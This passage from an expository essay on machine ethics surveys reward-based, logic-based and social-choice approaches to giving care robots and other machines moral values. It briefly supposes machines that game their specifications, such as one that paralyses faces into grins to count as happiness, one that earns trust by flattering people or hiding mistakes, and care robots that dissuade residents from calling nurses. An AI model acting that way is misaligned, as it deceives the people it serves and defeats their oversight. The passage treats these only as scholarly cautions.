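*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Provably Incentivising Alignment with Value Systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several moral values. Its example is a self-driving car whose values are safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own goal). How the car learns to behave depends on the order of these values.

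The 2023 workshop paper details an earlier version. The designer supplies a reward function for each value and a strict ranking of the values, in which achievement cannot come first. The algorithm finds the policies that are optimal for some set of positive weights, picks the best one under the ranking, and solves for small weights that make that policy optimal. An ordinary learner with a single reward can then find the policy.

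In the car example, safety ranked first, then comfort, then achievement. The car received 14 for arriving, lost 1 for each other step, and lost 10 each time it hit a pedestrian or drove over a bumpy area. It learned to reach its destination without doing either, for an achievement total of 6. A policy that maximised achievement alone would have scored 10 on that value but incurred 27.5 in expected penalties on the other two. The weights that produced the careful driving were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety and comfort had smaller weights than achievement, despite ranking above it, because their penalties were already large enough to make the car avoid pedestrians and bumpy areas.

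The guarantee takes a long time to compute. In a synthetic test by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, the computation took almost five hours with seven values and about 820,000 states, and almost every configuration with more than seven values took over ten hours. Finding the candidate policies took nearly all of that time. If people later change the order of the values, the designer can reuse the candidates and repeat only the last two steps, which took a fraction of a second.

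Knoks and Slavkovik object to counting achievement as a moral value. They think it belongs to self-interest, so a car that ranks achievement above comfort will sometimes sacrifice a moral value to its own goal. The 2023 paper defends the choice by citing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic human values includes achievement. But a list of what people value cannot show that arriving quickly is a moral consideration. A better defence would be that the car's goal is its passenger's. Even then, a delay is a moral failure when an ambulance reaches someone late, but probably not when a car gets its owner to the cinema a minute late.

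### What a reward can mean

Knoks and Slavkovik also examine which moral terms fit each part of a reinforcement learner. They argue that a reward cannot represent rightness, because rightness does not come in degrees. Instead, they count an action as right in a given state if the optimal policy includes it. An action can therefore be bad on its own and still be right. For example, Annie's robot receives a reward of −1 for a failed reminder, but with the lower penalty the best policy is to keep reminding her.

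The closest match they find for a reward is "good in a respect". Meeting a friend for dinner instead of saving a drowning child is good in that it keeps a promise and bad in that it lets the child drown. A standard learner, however, has only one reward, so it can represent only one such respect. Their counterexample is a choice between smoking a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and going for a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. If smoking scores 3 for pleasure and −5 for health, a single reward records only the total, −2. A mildly unpleasant activity with no effect on health could also score −2. A machine that stored only this number could not identify health as the objection to smoking, or work out that a harmless cigarette would remove it.

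Knoks and Slavkovik object to treating each reward as a reason for or against an action, because there are usually several reasons for and against the same action. They also worry about adding up reasons that differ in kind. They therefore prefer designs with a vector of rewards, which at least leave room for different moral reasons.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want the moral reward to be separate from the reward for the agent's task. In one of the "vegan" *Pac-Man* systems, the researchers inferred a reward from demonstrations in which players avoided eating ghosts. This reward mixed points for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it gives no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral or immoral, even when the agent spares every ghost.

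One objection is that a vector with a fixed ranking still cannot adjust to the situation. Suppose a child is swimming safely and would merely enjoy having you watch, but you have promised to be a witness at your friend's wedding. If welfare always ranks above promises, you have to miss the wedding.

A weighted sum handles this example, because a small benefit to the child adds little to the total. A forced promise needs an exception, which the designer can add by making the reward function for promise-keeping depend on context and return 0 when the promise was forced. But every exception then has to go into the reward functions, where people who approve only the list of values will not see it. Default rules with priorities are another solution, because the priorities can depend on the circumstances.

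### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

All the rewards so far have been Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Earlier events affect the reward only if the state records them, so Markov rewards can't express some simple fairness requirements.

Suppose Annie's robot phones one of her two children every morning and one every evening with news of her. Annie wants each child to get one call a day and does not mind which child gets the morning call. The state records only whether it is morning or evening. The morning call earns a reward of *a* if it goes to her son and *b* if it goes to her daughter, and the evening call earns *c* and *d* respectively.

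| Schedule | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Son, then daughter | yes | *a* + *d* |
| Daughter, then son | yes | *b* + *c* |
| Son twice | no | *a* + *c* |
| Daughter twice | no | *b* + *d* |

The two fair schedules have the same total reward as the two unfair ones, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. So whatever numbers the designer picks, at least one fair schedule earns no more than one of the unfair ones.

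This is a version of a two-state task that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, and as an ordering of an agent's possible sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction but must always go in the same one.

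To see how often such tasks arise, Abel, Dabney and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment exactly. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both, which would matter to a manufacturer that sells the same robot to many homes.

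If the robot needs only one fair schedule, a designer can set *a* and *d* to 1 and *b* and *c* to 0. This makes "son, then daughter" the unique best policy, with a total of 2, and is good enough if the robot can always follow that schedule. But the other fair schedule now totals 0, while each unfair one totals 1. If the son stopped answering in the mornings, a robot choosing among the remaining schedules by reward would phone the daughter twice instead of phoning her in the morning and him in the evening.

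Rewards also have trouble representing a preference for lotteries. If two patients have equal claims to the last dose of a drug, many people would think it fairest to toss a coin. But the expected reward of choosing at random is the average of the rewards for the two choices, so it can never be higher than both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) illustrates the general point with rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy. The designer can get round this by making the coin toss a separate action and rewarding the robot for tossing the coin and accepting the result.

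That solution changes what the robot represents, which also works for the phone calls. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies that the limits Abel, Dabney and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same set of states. If the evening state also records who got the morning call, the designer can give a reward of 1 for phoning the other child. Both fair schedules then total 1 and both unfair ones total 0.

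With two calls a day, a complete record of 30 days has 2⁶⁰ possible values, or about a billion billion, which is too many for the robot to try each one. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. If only the monthly balance between the son and the daughter matters, the robot can store just the number of calls to the son, which has 61 possible values. But somebody must first decide that only the balance matters, even if the daughter gets all her calls in the first two weeks.

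### Values without a common scale

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single reward may be inadequate when several values or stakeholders conflict. Many philosophers go further and think some pairs of values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

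Suppose Annie has to choose between a care home near her daughter and staying in her own house, and she judges neither to be better. A designer who treats the two as equally good must accept that any small improvement to the care home, such as a slightly larger window, would make it the better choice. Annie may reasonably say that the window changes nothing. No single score for each option can reproduce her judgements, because unequal scores would rank one option above the other, and equal scores would rank the improved care home above the house.

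Vectors can represent what she thinks. The care home might score (8, 3) for safety and independence, the house (3, 8), and the care home with the larger window (8.1, 3). One option counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The improved care home is then better than the original, but neither is better or worse than the house. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option is better in this sense.

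Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to the protocols of organisations such as fire departments, which may value both professionalism and closeness to the public. They consider it difficult to define a function that perfectly captures preferences between values, so they assume only that a protocol is preferable if it is better in the Pareto sense. Their method computes the Pareto-optimal protocols, and the organisation's decision-makers choose among them.

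The usual reply is that choosing forces a trade-off anyway, since Annie cannot live in both places. If her robot tells the nurse, and she gains 1 unit of health but loses 5 units of privacy, the robot has acted as if a unit of health were worth at least five times as much as a unit of privacy. Its choice implies a weight even if the designer declines to state one.

This reply is right about behaviour, and it is a good reason to make a machine's trade-offs visible. But it does not show that the values had a common scale before the choice. Annie can move into the care home without believing it is better, and staying in her house would not have been a mistake. A single decision is also very little evidence of a weight, since the call to the nurse fits a health weight of 6 or 600. If the designer turns the decision into a precise weight, the robot will apply that weight to cases Annie never considered.

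Leaving the choice to people avoids this, but it takes time. A fire chief can compare protocols months before a fire, while a robot alone with Annie at night has to act on a choice somebody has already made.

### Preferences as a substitute for values

Many designers would settle these trade-offs by asking Annie what she prefers. A classic result in decision theory seems to justify this. If someone's preferences among gambles are complete (she can compare any two options) and consistent, and meet a few further conditions, then some utility function gives a higher expected value to whichever gamble she prefers. That function would then be a natural choice for the robot's reward.

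Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. One of their objections is that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. A thick concept, such as "undignified" or "cruel", both describes and evaluates. Suppose Annie prefers silence to a reminder when she has visitors. If she finds the reminder undignified, the robot should also close the bathroom door when it helps her wash. If she merely dislikes interruptions, her preference is no reason to close the door. She ranks silence over a reminder in both cases, so the ranking doesn't determine what the robot should do about the door.

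Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that utility functions do not allow for the possibility that values are incommensurable. If Annie cannot rank the care home against her house, her preferences are incomplete and the classic result does not apply. They deny that this would make her irrational, because they think rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory also does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Someone who enjoys humiliating his carers can have consistent preferences, and a robot that maximised his utility would help him humiliate them.

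A defender of preferences can answer the first objection by describing the options in more detail. Annie could rank "silence, out of respect for her dignity" above "silence, because nobody cares". With enough detail, preferences could reflect any value she holds. But nobody can ask her about every such option, so the robot has to extend a few answers to many new cases. To do that well, it needs her reasons for those answers.

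Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. Annie's robot would then follow the standards of a good carer, which would give great weight to her wishes but also consider other things. These standards would rule out helping to humiliate the staff. They would also limit the influence of the robot's owner, whereas simply switching to another person's preferences would not. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a system that perfectly follows the intentions of the organisation operating it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. For instance, a care company that wants to cut staff costs might have its robots persuade residents not to call a nurse.

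Preferences have the advantage of leaving Annie in charge of her own life, whereas a standard of good care negotiated by doctors, relatives and manufacturers might allow them to overrule her for her own good. Engineers could still use rewards to train the robot to meet this standard, giving it a positive number when it acts as a good carer would, but they would first have to state what a good carer does when a competent adult says no.

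## Representing moral principles as logical rules

Suppose the designers of Annie's robot decide that a good carer accepts a competent adult's refusal. They could give the robot this principle as a rule to obey, instead of a reward that it trades against other rewards. But a program can only reason with a rule that has an exact form, which designers usually look for in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

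### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic adds an operator, O, to ordinary logic. If *a* stands for "the robot accepts Annie's refusal", then O*a* means that the robot is obliged to accept it. With ¬ for "not", O¬*a* means that accepting it is forbidden, and ¬O¬*a* means that accepting it is permitted. If *c* stands for "Annie is competent", the designers can write their principle as *c* → O*a*. The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, so the whole statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.

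The system that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the most cited and studied is standard deontic logic. It has two main principles about obligation:

- If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*. For example, if it ought to be that the robot locks the medicine cabinet if it opens it, and it ought to open it, then it ought to lock it.
- If O*p*, then ¬O¬*p*. In other words, obligations never conflict.

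Logicians usually take O*p* to mean that *p* is true in every acceptable possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. This works badly for risky choices. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, someone with $5 can either keep it or gamble it and end up with $10 or nothing. The best world is one in which she gambles and wins. If she ought to do whatever she does in the best worlds, she ought to gamble, however poor the odds. A care robot that reasoned like this would choose a dangerous treatment whenever the treatment's best outcome was better than every alternative.

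Standard deontic logic also can't express advice that falls short of a requirement. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" makes sense in English, but its translation, ¬O*p* ∧ O*p*, where *p* means "you attend", is a contradiction. Designers who think the robot ought to keep Annie company but is allowed to do something else need a richer logic with separate operators for "must" and "ought".

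### Ranked principles

Standard deontic logic rules out conflicts between obligations, but the principles people want machines to follow often conflict. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied machines that have to choose between such principles. They proposed an "ethical policy", a finite list of principles ranked from the least to the most unethical to violate, with ties allowed.

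In one example, a crewless aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
| Field containing people | do not harm people |

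The aircraft chooses the least unethical site available, so it lands on the road only if there is no empty field. The policy does not rank the road above the power lines, because both violate the same principle. The agent depends on external components to identify which of its options violate which principles (the right-hand column), as Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*.

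Charisi and colleagues also report that Germany's transport ministry planned a ranking of this kind for driverless cars, under which a car should always damage property rather than injure a person. The ministry wanted to forbid cars from classifying people by age or size as well. No ranking of principles could express that ban, because it restricts which facts the rules may mention.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that a care robot needs ranked principles because utilities alone can produce the wrong choice. In their example, a hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. If charging first would save 1.5 lives on average and staying would save one, a robot guided by utilities alone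 leaves the patient however high the designer sets the utility *u* of a life, because 1.5*u* is always more than *u*.

Some ethicists would say the robot ought to stay. Baum and colleagues think that even those who disagree should not build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it leave a dying patient would not trust it. A top-ranked principle against abandoning a dying patient would keep the robot in the room. A designer could get the same behaviour by setting a huge penalty for leaving, but the penalty would then encode the same principle as a number.

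### Duties that arise after a duty is broken

A robot also needs rules for what to do after it has broken a rule, because its sensors will fail and its battery will run down. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle that shows why standard deontic logic handles such rules badly. It consists of four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
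3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | statement 1 |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | statement 2 |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | statement 3 |
| 4 | ¬*g* | statement 4 |
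| 5 | O*t* | lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | O¬*t* | lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O¬*t* | line 5, because obligations never conflict |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could derive an obligation to do anything.

Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If line 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional written with the arrow is true whenever its first part is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn his neighbours' house down" would be true for the same reason. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1, and so does "it ought to be that if Jones stays at home, he burns their house down".

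Another quick solution is to drop the principle that obligations never conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few people accept this solution. Jones would still have a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, although the four statements describe no such dilemma. In the usual systems, a single such dilemma also makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. In the encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, someone promises to help a friend, fails to turn up and therefore ought to apologise. The logic then implies that she ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

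Most later logics add an operator, O(*q* | *p*), which means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. Logicians then have to decide when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. Factual detachment derives O*q* from O(*q* | *p*) if *p* is true, while deontic detachment derives it if *p* is obligatory. Accepting both recreates the puzzle, since Jones would be obliged both to tell his neighbours, because he ought to go, and not to tell them, because he isn't going.

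Each rule also causes problems on its own. Deontic detachment implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he will not come. Factual detachment fails in a case from James Forrester. If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose he is going to kill her. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still decide not to kill her.

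A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. Once it is too late for Jones to go, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Doe can still spare his mother, so it does not follow that he ought to kill her gently.

Logics differ over what counts as settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones derive an agent's "actual" obligations from what is fixed given the agent's decisions, and its "ideal" obligations from what would be fixed whatever the agent decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, since nobody can both keep a promise and apologise for breaking it.

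Whether a robot's logic should treat its own decisions as settled is partly a moral choice. Suppose Annie's robot has decided to skip the eight o'clock reminder but still has time to give it, and it has a rule to tell the nurse about skipped reminders. If its logic treats the decision as settled, the robot can move straight on to telling the nurse. If not, its duty is still to remind Annie. The second option seems better, because a machine should not escape a duty just by deciding to ignore it.

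### The smart home that would not evacuate

A consistent set of rules can still give a terrible answer in a particular case. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they programmed with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad effects. These ethical rules stopped the home from evacuating people from a fire at night.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine distinguishes causing a grave harm as a means to a good end from causing it as a side effect. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people may kill one person on another track, but that person's death does not help save the five. Killing someone for organs that will save five others uses the death as a means, so the doctrine forbids it.

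The smart home ran on Juno, a new version of software that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, had written to let robots reason with several ethical principles. Its version of double effect came from a formalisation by Martin Mose Bentzen. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model contains four causal rules:

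- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses up resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model lists no other utilities, so the calculation here sets them to 0. The model also specifies the intended consequence of each action. For turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on, and for an evacuation attempt, it is that people leave.

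During a fire at night, the home obviously ought to turn on the lights and evacuate the occupants. This action is permissible only if it meets all five conditions in this table. The last two columns show the effect of two repairs.

| Condition | Published model | Cost moved to electricity | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action's own utility is at least 0 | met (0) | met (0) | met (0) |
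| 2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0 | not met (lights on, −1) | met (0 and 0) | met (0, 0 and 10) |
| 3. Some intended consequence has a utility above 0 | not met (−1 and 0) | not met (0 and 0) | met (10) |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | not met | met | met |
| 5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0 | met (10 − 1 = 9) | met (9) | met (9) |

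Condition 4 depends on a definition of cause. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. If the lights had been off, people could not have seen, so they would not have left and would not have been safe. The lights being on is therefore a bad consequence that serves as a means to a good one.

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4 for the failure, but their printed model also fails conditions 2 and 3. It fails condition 2 because the home intends the lights to be on, which has a negative utility. It fails condition 3 because the model lists leaving the house, but not being safe, as an intended consequence of the evacuation. This omission would forbid an evacuation even in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. The printed example is a simplified version of the model they built, so the full version may have avoided this.

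The other three options are impermissible too. Doing nothing adds up to 0, for example, and condition 5 requires more than 0. The home therefore has no permissible response to the fire.

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher have since come to favour treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0, and a new consequence, "electricity used", has the utility of −1. No causal rule depends on electricity being used, so it is not a means to anything. This repairs conditions 2 and 4, but meeting condition 3 also requires listing safety as an intended consequence. Condition 2 could still fail on a strict reading, because Dennis and Fisher's formula requires intended consequences to have a utility above 0, and leaving the house has a utility of exactly 0. Their wording allows a utility of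 0, as does the table.

An earlier model of a smart home came close to this repaired version. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues assigned the −1 to electricity and made safety a goal of the whole system, so any action that led to safety counted as aiming at it. At night, their model also assigns a utility of −1 to people being awake. They used the model with other ethical theories, but a designer who combined it with double effect would bring the fault back by adding the sensible causal rule that people must be awake to leave the house. Waking them would then be a bad means to a good end, so the home would not wake them.

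Assigning negative utility to a later event in the causal chain can also make too many acts permissible. For example, if someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it from hitting five people, a modeller could give "the man is hit" a utility of 0 and make his death a further consequence of the impact, with a utility of −1. Only the impact stops the trolley, so the death is no longer a means to anything and the push meets condition 4. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm seems too close to the means to be separated from it.

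A more faithful repair would apply condition 4 only to grave harms, since the traditional doctrine is about grave harms. Someone would then have to specify which harms are grave, but a slightly higher electricity bill would not count.

Stakeholders can read explicit rules and sign them off, as supporters of top-down design often say, and still miss a fault in how the rules combine. The family in this house could have approved every line of the model, because lights do use electricity, safety is worth much more, and people need to see to find the door. The fault appears only when someone combines the −1 with the causal rules and condition 4, and the researchers who wrote the model also missed it. Translating the model into plain English would make each line easier to read, but the fault would be just as hard to spot.

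Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues had already found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action, because this can require a strong grasp of the causal network. The family's values were never in doubt, so better interviews with stakeholders would not have solved this problem.

### Proving that a program obeys its rules

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people actually want. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, illustrates the difference. They programmed a small humanoid robot with Asimov's laws and had a second robot play a human. Both moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing two objects, one of which the researchers declared dangerous.

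The program represents harm as closeness to the dangerous object. It first compares plans by how near they leave the human to that object. If there is no significant difference, it compares how near the robot gets to the place the human ordered it to go, and then how near the robot comes to danger. Unlike Van Dang's robot, which added up its scores, this robot keeps Asimov's laws in strict order. It obeyed an order to walk to the dangerous object, but when the human walked towards that object, it moved to intercept them, even when it had an order to carry out.

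Bremner and colleagues then used a model checker to try every combination of results that these comparisons could produce. They proved one property for each law. The property for the third law is that the robot chooses a plan that is more dangerous to itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or worse at obeying the order. With two plans to choose from, the checker examined 1,192 states and took less than a minute per property. With three plans, the researchers stopped the unfinished check after a week.

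Bremner and colleagues finished the proof by assuming that comparisons are never circular, so that if plan A is safer than plan B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Without this assumption, the checker had found cases in which the robot chose no plan because circular comparisons left it without a best one. Even with the assumption, the checker had to examine 1.7 million states and took about three days per property. The assumption is reasonable for distances between objects, and they suggest that a monitor could check such assumptions while the robot is running.

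Like the proof about Winfield's robot, this one would hold even if the rules were bad. A robot that classed a hot cooker as dangerous would block Annie's path even if she were on her way to turn it off. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and did not think they were a viable code of ethics. Dennis and Fisher also say that this work did not validate whether the robot's preferences matched its stakeholders' values. Even the distances at which the program counts something as dangerous have moral content. For example, a robot with a larger safety distance for itself will be more inclined to protect itself.

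Dennis and Fisher propose validating rules with scenarios, in which the designers decide what the machine ought to do in a given situation and then check that its rules produce that action. They did this for the aircraft by testing every combination of the available landing sites. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuates during a fire, regardless of the time of day or any other condition. Scenarios are also much better to show to stakeholders than the model itself, because anyone can judge whether a house should evacuate during a fire, and a violation would reveal the fault straight away.

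Scenarios cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and somebody has to supply the right answers. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any preferences that seem contrary to standard ethics. Whoever wrote those scenarios would then have considerable power over what the users could teach the machine.

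### Applying a rule to new cases

Bremner and colleagues had to replace the word "harm" with a distance before their program could use it. Charisi and colleagues observe that designers can implement general moral terms only in a reduced way, preferably with one clear interpretation. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) argue that every rule is open to unlimited interpretations, including some nobody would approve of. They take this from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who in their reading showed that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A definition does not solve the problem, because somebody has to apply the definition too. If designers define happiness by how much people smile, a machine might satisfy the definition by paralysing people's faces into a grin.

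Badea and Artus compare this to the flying wedge, a tactic from American football in which a team linked arms and charged down the field in a V shape. The tactic was legal, but the sport outlawed it because it was dangerous and made the game dull. The rules had contained nothing about skill or flair. Badea and Artus think that people often do not know they hold a value until something threatens it. If so, no designer could list all the relevant values in advance.

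This argument applies most strongly to machines that search for their own ways of achieving a goal. Like the football team, they can find tactics their designers never considered. The Asimov robot will never find a new interpretation of "within 1.5 metres". If its rule is wrong, the mistake is in the formula its designers chose, and they can look for it before anyone uses the robot. Badea and Artus add that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world, and recommend giving it no more power than its moral reasoning can safely guide. For example, a system that only advises a nurse can do less damage than one that gives Annie her pills.

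They also recommend giving machines values such as "being trusted", which people can measure by asking those who deal with the machine. The machine would not need a definition of honesty, because people's reactions would guide it. But a machine can earn trust by flattering people or hiding its mistakes, and Charisi and colleagues warn that trust is not the same as ethics.

Moral particularists have a different objection to rules. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Badea and Artus retell a case from Plato that can illustrate this. You have borrowed a friend's knife, and he comes in a rage to demand it back so that he can kill someone. His ownership of the knife is normally a good reason to return it, but here it seems to have little or no force. If reasons can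 change in this way without limit, no finite set of rules will give the right answer in every case.

The obvious reply is to add an exception, such as "return what you borrow unless the owner will use it to hurt someone". Many logics allow general rules with exceptions, and Horty's logic of reasons also lets some rules take priority over others. A particularist will answer that the exceptions have exceptions. If your friend needs his knife back to defend himself against an attacker, you should return it even though he will use it to hurt someone. The exceptions might eventually run out, because the way reasons change from case to case might follow a complicated but finite pattern. But nobody has written that pattern down, so a designer cannot rely on it.

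Designers can avoid much of the dispute by restricting the machine to a narrow job. Charisi and colleagues think symbolic rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context of each decision. A robot that only dispenses pills, for example, will never have to decide whether to return a knife to an angry friend. But some patients will still refuse their pills, and a word like "competent" is difficult to apply even in this job.

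Rules can also change with the context. In Juno, Dennis and colleagues let the home use different utilities when a stated condition is true. In one example, having the lights off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. Turning off a light in the evening has a total utility of 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves it on. At night the total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the home turns it off.

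Designers still have to foresee how contexts will combine. Juno requires any two contexts that can occur together to agree on their utilities. If the night context gives visibility a value of 0, a designer cannot simply add a fire context that gives it a high value, because fires can happen at night. She has to anticipate this and rewrite the night context to exclude fires.

When designers fail to foresee a problem, they can revise the rules afterwards, as the football authorities did. Legislators do the same with tax law, amending it each time somebody finds a new loophole. This is reasonable for tax, because the state can often do without the lost money for a year. But if a smart home fails to evacuate its occupants, someone may die before anybody learns that the rules were wrong. Revision also requires a person who notices the failure and has the authority to change the rule, and Annie,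 her daughter and the manufacturer may each think they should be that person.

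## Choosing whose values to collect, which ones matter and how to combine them

One way to settle a dispute between Annie, her daughter and the manufacturer is to ask all of them what matters and build the robot around the combined answer. Designers might hope that this would keep their own moral views out of the machine. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it cannot, because a society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. What the machine finds depends on three choices:

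- Standing: whose values count.
- Measurement: how the designers find out what those people value.
- Aggregation: how they combine the answers into one basis for action.

Designers cannot leave these choices to the public or to the machine, because any procedure for making them already needs participants and a rule for combining their answers. Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid thinking about ethics by consulting people. Consultation can still be worthwhile because people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but at most it reduces how far designers impose their own views.

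### Whose values count

A self-driving car that learns from its occupants' driving habits will probably learn to drive fast, and the people affected by its pollution will have no say in how it drives. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on how they drove, which is a large difference across a worldwide fleet.

Giving standing to more people is hard. About a quarter of humanity is under 15 and excluded from elections. Future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive, but nobody can survey them. A robot that looks after livestock could learn only from the farm's managers, or also from how the animals behave. When someone with standing cannot answer, the designers must choose another person to answer for them. If Annie develops dementia, her daughter is the obvious choice, even if the two disagreed about privacy while Annie was well.

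The way values are measured can change the result, even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while a car that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. Studies of how much people care about the future have the same problem. Across 41 studies, the yearly rate at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6%, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from their methods.

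Some writers would avoid such contradictions by measuring what people would want after long reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children. Designers who prefer reflective values must also decide how long people should reflect, and whether alone or in a group.

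### General lists of values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides learning people's values into three stages. Identification finds which values are relevant to a decision, estimation finds how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the rankings. The evidence is what people do and the reasons they give for it. No stage covers whose values count, so someone must already have decided whose actions and reasons to study.

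Identification is easy to overlook because many methods start after it has been done. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, learn what values mean and how much weight people give them, but start with the relevant values already named. The quickest way to name the values is to take a general list from psychology. Schwartz's ten basic values are tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for those close to you). *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) explains that he arrived at them by combining theory with importance ratings from people in different cultures. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, has a shorter list: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

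General lists of values let researchers compare countries and decades, and a designer who adopts one cannot quietly leave out a value that is inconvenient for the product. But they are a poor guide to particular decisions. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking people about a switch to green energy. People would find it easier to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between "security" and "self-direction", and their choice would tell a policymaker more. People's rankings may also depend on the situation, so someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

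General lists of human values can also omit values that matter in a machine's job. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that the chatbot often expressed values such as "logical coherence", which few of the human lists included. Schwartz's list was incomplete for this purpose but still relevant, since all of his values seemed to have an equivalent among the chatbot's.

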